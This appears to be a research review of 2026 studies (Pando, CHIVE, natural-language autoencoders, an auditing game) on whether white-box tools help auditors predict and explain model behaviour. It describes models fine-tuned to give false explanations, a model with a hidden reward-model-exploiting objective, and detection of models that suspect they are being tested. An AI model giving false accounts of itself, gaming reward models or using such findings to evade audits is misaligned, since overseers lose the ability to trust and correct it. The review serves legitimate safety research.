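Prefilling can work better than an SAE that looks useful, as it did on AuditBench. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder. It affects any test in which the model can describe its own behaviour, because a white-box tool may appear to help when a better question would have produced the same information. Safety researchers mostly want these tools for cases where the model's account of itself is missing or false. Two studies in 2026 tested tools on predicting a model's decisions, and one controlled whether the model's explanations were true.

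### A limit on what a tool can add

Suppose an auditor wants to predict Y, a model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. The auditor has D, a record of earlier inputs and answers, and V, the model's own explanation. A white-box tool adds an output W. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much W can help:

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the auditor learns about Y from W beyond what D, V and X already reveal. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If W only repeats the model's explanation, I is zero and the tool cannot raise accuracy. If W adds 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

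A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose the record puts the probability of "yes" at 50%, and the tool correctly moves it to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the tool's information is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats. But if the record had put the probability at 80%, and the tool moved it to 90% or 70%, the auditor would predict "yes" every time and gain no accuracy, even though the tool would still carry about 0.03 nats. The amount of new information therefore limits the gain in accuracy but doesn't guarantee any gain.

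The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. Its accuracy can't rise by more than the average change in its probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that change based on how much information produced it.

The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and real auditors fall short of that. An agent that uses the record poorly could benefit from a tool that adds no information, because the tool does some of the analysis for it.

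### Planted rules with true and false explanations

In an experiment published in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible policy violations. Each input describes a case with ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. One tree might flag a request only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

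A third of the models learned only to give the decision. Another third also learned to give the true reason. The rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second decision tree that uses none of the same fields. A model in this last group might base its decision on logging but say this was because the user was unauthorised.

An agent saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 read the ten examples, along with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the remaining inputs. For the prefilling baseline, the researchers wrote "yes, because" or "no, because" after each known decision and let the model continue for ten tokens. All the agents used the same prompts and examples, so only the extra information differed.

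The table gives the average share of correct predictions. The last column instead gives an F1 score for how well the fields in the agent's rule matched those the model used, measured on the models with no explanation. Circuit tracing gives the agent a graph of how the model's internal features affect one another and the answer.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields named (F1) |
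|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| + prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| + relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| + ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| + SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| + logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| + circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

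When the model explained itself truthfully, prefilling was the best method, 8.8 points better than the examples alone. When the explanations were false, prefilling did slightly worse than the examples alone, and the agent named fields from the false explanation more often than chance. An auditor usually can't tell whether a model's explanations are true. If true and false explanations were equally likely, prefilling would average about 77% and relevance patching about 79%.

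Relevance patching raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% on the models with no explanation, or about four more correct predictions out of 90. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three conditions. Most scores have a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

Some of the gain from relevance patching may come from information that GPT-5.1 could have found in the ten examples itself. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and lets the rest vote. This program never looks inside the model, but it scored 77.1% on the models with no explanation and 78.5% on those with false ones, almost the same as relevance patching. It assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't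 know, but its success still shows that GPT-5.1 had not used everything in the examples. The program was worse at identifying the right fields, with an F1 of 68.0% against 78.4% for relevance patching, so relevance patching probably supplied new information as well.

Predicting a decision takes more than knowing which fields matter. When rules used four fields, relevance patching identified the fields far better than the examples alone (an F1 of 56.7% against 34.0%), but every agent's accuracy was between 57% and 61%. Such a rule has 15 branching points, and ten examples give little information about the threshold at each one. The tool helped most when there were only three examples, where the agent using it scored about ten points higher than the examples-only agent on models with no explanation or a false one.

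### Which fields are present and which ones matter

A gradient method measures how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input. It starts from the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no":

Δ(x) = score(yes) − score(no)

It then works backwards through the network to find how quickly Δ would change if each token's input vector changed slightly. A field's importance is the size of this effect added up over its tokens.

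Relevance patching does the same backward calculation with modified rules, because ordinary gradients can miss an input that matters. This can happen at the steps where a language model rescales its activations. In a toy version, the model divides a number by its absolute value, so 4 becomes 4/4 = 1. Changing 4 to 4.1 still gives 1, so the gradient is zero and the number appears irrelevant, even though a negative number would give −1. Relevance patching holds the divisor fixed at 4, which makes the rate of change 1/4. Multiplying that by the input gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, which credits the input with the whole output. The method makes similar simplifications at other steps.

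One of the car models answers "yes" whenever the car is used. For one used BMW, relevance patching gave the condition field the highest importance, 7.85, ahead of price at 6.82 and colour at 0.91. The lead over price is small, which is one reason to give the agent averages over all ten examples. The logit lens showed "yes" emerging by layer 12, but not why. The SAE tools listed latents for car brands, car models and the condition of items. The condition latent is relevant, but an agent can't tell whether it is active because the condition decides the answer or only because the prompt mentions it.

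Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 car models. They analyzed the importance scores that each tool gave to the five fields with two possible values. Whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. The figure was 19% for ordinary gradients and at most 2.3% for the SAE tools and the logit lens. The field's name alone explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores. Relevance patching and gradients also distinguished the fields in the rule from the others, with an AUROC above 0.79 for every field, while SAE scores were at chance.

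The SAE part of this analysis is rough. It counts a latent towards a field if the latent's description mentions the field, so it would miss an important latent with a vague or wrong description. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma, before it learned the rules. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data might have kept the models closer to the original, but it didn't help the SAE methods.

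The researchers also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the tools. It tested 78 variants, at a cost of about $600, and discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones with SAE latents and attention weights. The best agent it built combined relevance patching with candidate rules checked against the examples. This agent scored 80.6% on kinds of decision not used during its development, against 79.2% for relevance patching, a difference well within the margin of error.

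*Pando* treats its negative results as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits, arguing that a tool that fails on a small model with a simple, known rule is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. That is reasonable for finding which parts of a prompt determine a decision, but weaker for other tasks, because the benchmark's structure suits gradient methods. Every possible cause is one of ten named fields in the input, which a gradient method can rank. Such a method couldn't name a hidden goal that never appears in the prompt, but a tool that describes activations might. The agents also couldn't choose which examples to see, whereas a real auditor would pick inputs to test a suspicion.

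### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a rule into a model gives researchers a correct answer to check against, but the resulting behaviour may not resemble one that arises naturally. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues introduced CHIVE, a method for studying naturally occurring behaviour, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. A Claude model reads a target model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. To find the cause, it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

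In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The parameter names had evidently misled the model.

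The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They discarded claims in between, along with those that involved vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or effects that didn't recur when another agent made the same edit. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, and the main result was the same without this filtering.

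A predictor agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE. They could not edit the prompt or change activations, since that would mean running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The table gives the AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

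| Predictor | Conversation only | + activation oracle | + NLA | + SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them clearly hurt Gemini's predictions. The researchers also found no gain on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, when they changed the number of tool calls and the tokens each call covered, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles or NLAs, so they had good reason to hope for a better result.

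The agents did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims in which the edit mattered and 10% of those in which it didn't. More than 80% of these changes were towards predicting no effect. The changes lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% where the edit mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% where it didn't, so the loss and gain roughly cancelled out.

The tool's evidence was sometimes useful. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained code from a decompiler (a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program) as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea throughout the explanation and never mentioned decompilers. The agent correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake if the surrounding decompiler output were removed.

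In another case the NLA misled the agent. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA described Gemma as thinking of examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed where the name came from.

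Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools describe the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did matter, the NLA's output stated the causal link in only three. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to the conversation-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001. Similarly, in *Pando*, most tools revealed that a field was present but not whether the decision depended on it.

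All three tools in CHIVE read activations, so the study doesn't test the gradient methods that worked best in *Pando*. A gradient also depends on the model's weights, and it estimates how the output would change if the input did. That might help with CHIVE's claims, but it comes close to the kind of experiment the rules exclude. Nobody knows how high a read-only tool could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

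Anyone who can send prompts to the model can make the edit and see what happens, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A full investigation costs $1 to $2. They offer the benchmark as a stand-in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. A poor score on the benchmark suggests that a method will also do poorly on those questions but doesn't prove it, because a suspicion inside the model is a different kind of cause from a parameter name in a prompt.

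The researchers also tried to train the models to predict their own behavior better. In a follow-up question, they asked each model whether removing a hint from the prompt would have changed its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no, so neither answer was informative. After training on the results of CHIVE's experiments, both predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

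This improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's special knowledge of itself. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Training models to explain their behaviour freely worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict what the target would do, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

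### Why natural-language autoencoders helped in an audit

CHIVE's result seems to conflict with the result of Anthropic's auditing game, where the NLA raised agents' success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. Agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from the 2025 game. To win, an agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; listing the habits was not enough.

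Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to show one of its habits and then ran the NLA on the response. The descriptions identified the habit as an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Some named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases. The NLA's training text did not include that study, but the researchers had started the NLA from a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study.

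SAEs didn't reliably help the agents in any version of this test. The SAE had latents for individual habits but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers trained it only on general data, unlike the SAEs in the 2025 game, because they didn't want it to serve as an indirect way to search the planted documents.

The two results are compatible because the tasks depend on different kinds of evidence. In the auditing game, an out-of-place concept, such as "reward-model bias" in a description of an omelette recipe, gives the agent an obvious lead. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the agent has to decide which of many ordinary details mattered. Earlier experiments showed that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave out-of-place concepts in a model's activations, so the game may also overstate how useful NLAs would be on a flaw that arose in normal training. Anthropic calls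 the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of agents that could search only the pretraining data, which held the planted documents. Agents did better with the pretraining data alone than with all the data. With all the data, they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and looked there first. The grading may have slightly favoured the NLA, because the researchers had added a rule giving credit for evidence from inside the model. They added it after finding that the earlier grader undervalued such evidence, and they checked the new grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

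Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for suspicions that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them indicated that the model thought it was being tested. This method flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards suspecting a test and generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

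That makes the measure useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might work as well. They prefer the NLA because a model might lie in reply, or work out the answer only when asked. They don't report that comparison, so the elicitation confounder remains a possible objection.

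Karvonen and colleagues raise a related doubt about NLAs as a source of ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had described four cases in which an NLA suggested why a Claude model behaved strangely. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described the four behaviours, without the causes, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and asked for five guesses at each cause. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The test somewhat favours the models, because people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and because one behaviour, planning a rhyme in advance, was a published finding from 2025 that the models may have read about. Still, the results suggest that once somebody has noticed a behaviour, the hard part is often choosing between plausible causes, which is what CHIVE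 tests.

### Whether better autoencoders would do better

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on information that a model seems to have but can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B a text and asked it for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period in which a book was written. Then they asked again, replacing the text with NLA descriptions of the model's activations from reading it. The model answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, so the advantage didn't depend on one badly chosen question.

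Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Asking a stronger model is therefore the better method on these questions when an auditor has access to one. A developer auditing its most capable model has no stronger model to ask.

Bazzani and Mossing then improved the NLA. They gave it activations from 28 layers instead of one, added a summary of earlier tokens, and rewarded it for claims that a judge could confirm. Its scores rose on most of their tests. One exception was a smaller version of CHIVE's problem. They showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed, and asked a judge to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error.

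Scores on this test improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, even though the descriptions got better in other ways. Bazzani and Mossing suggest, citing CHIVE, that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, describing the activations more accurately would not improve these predictions.
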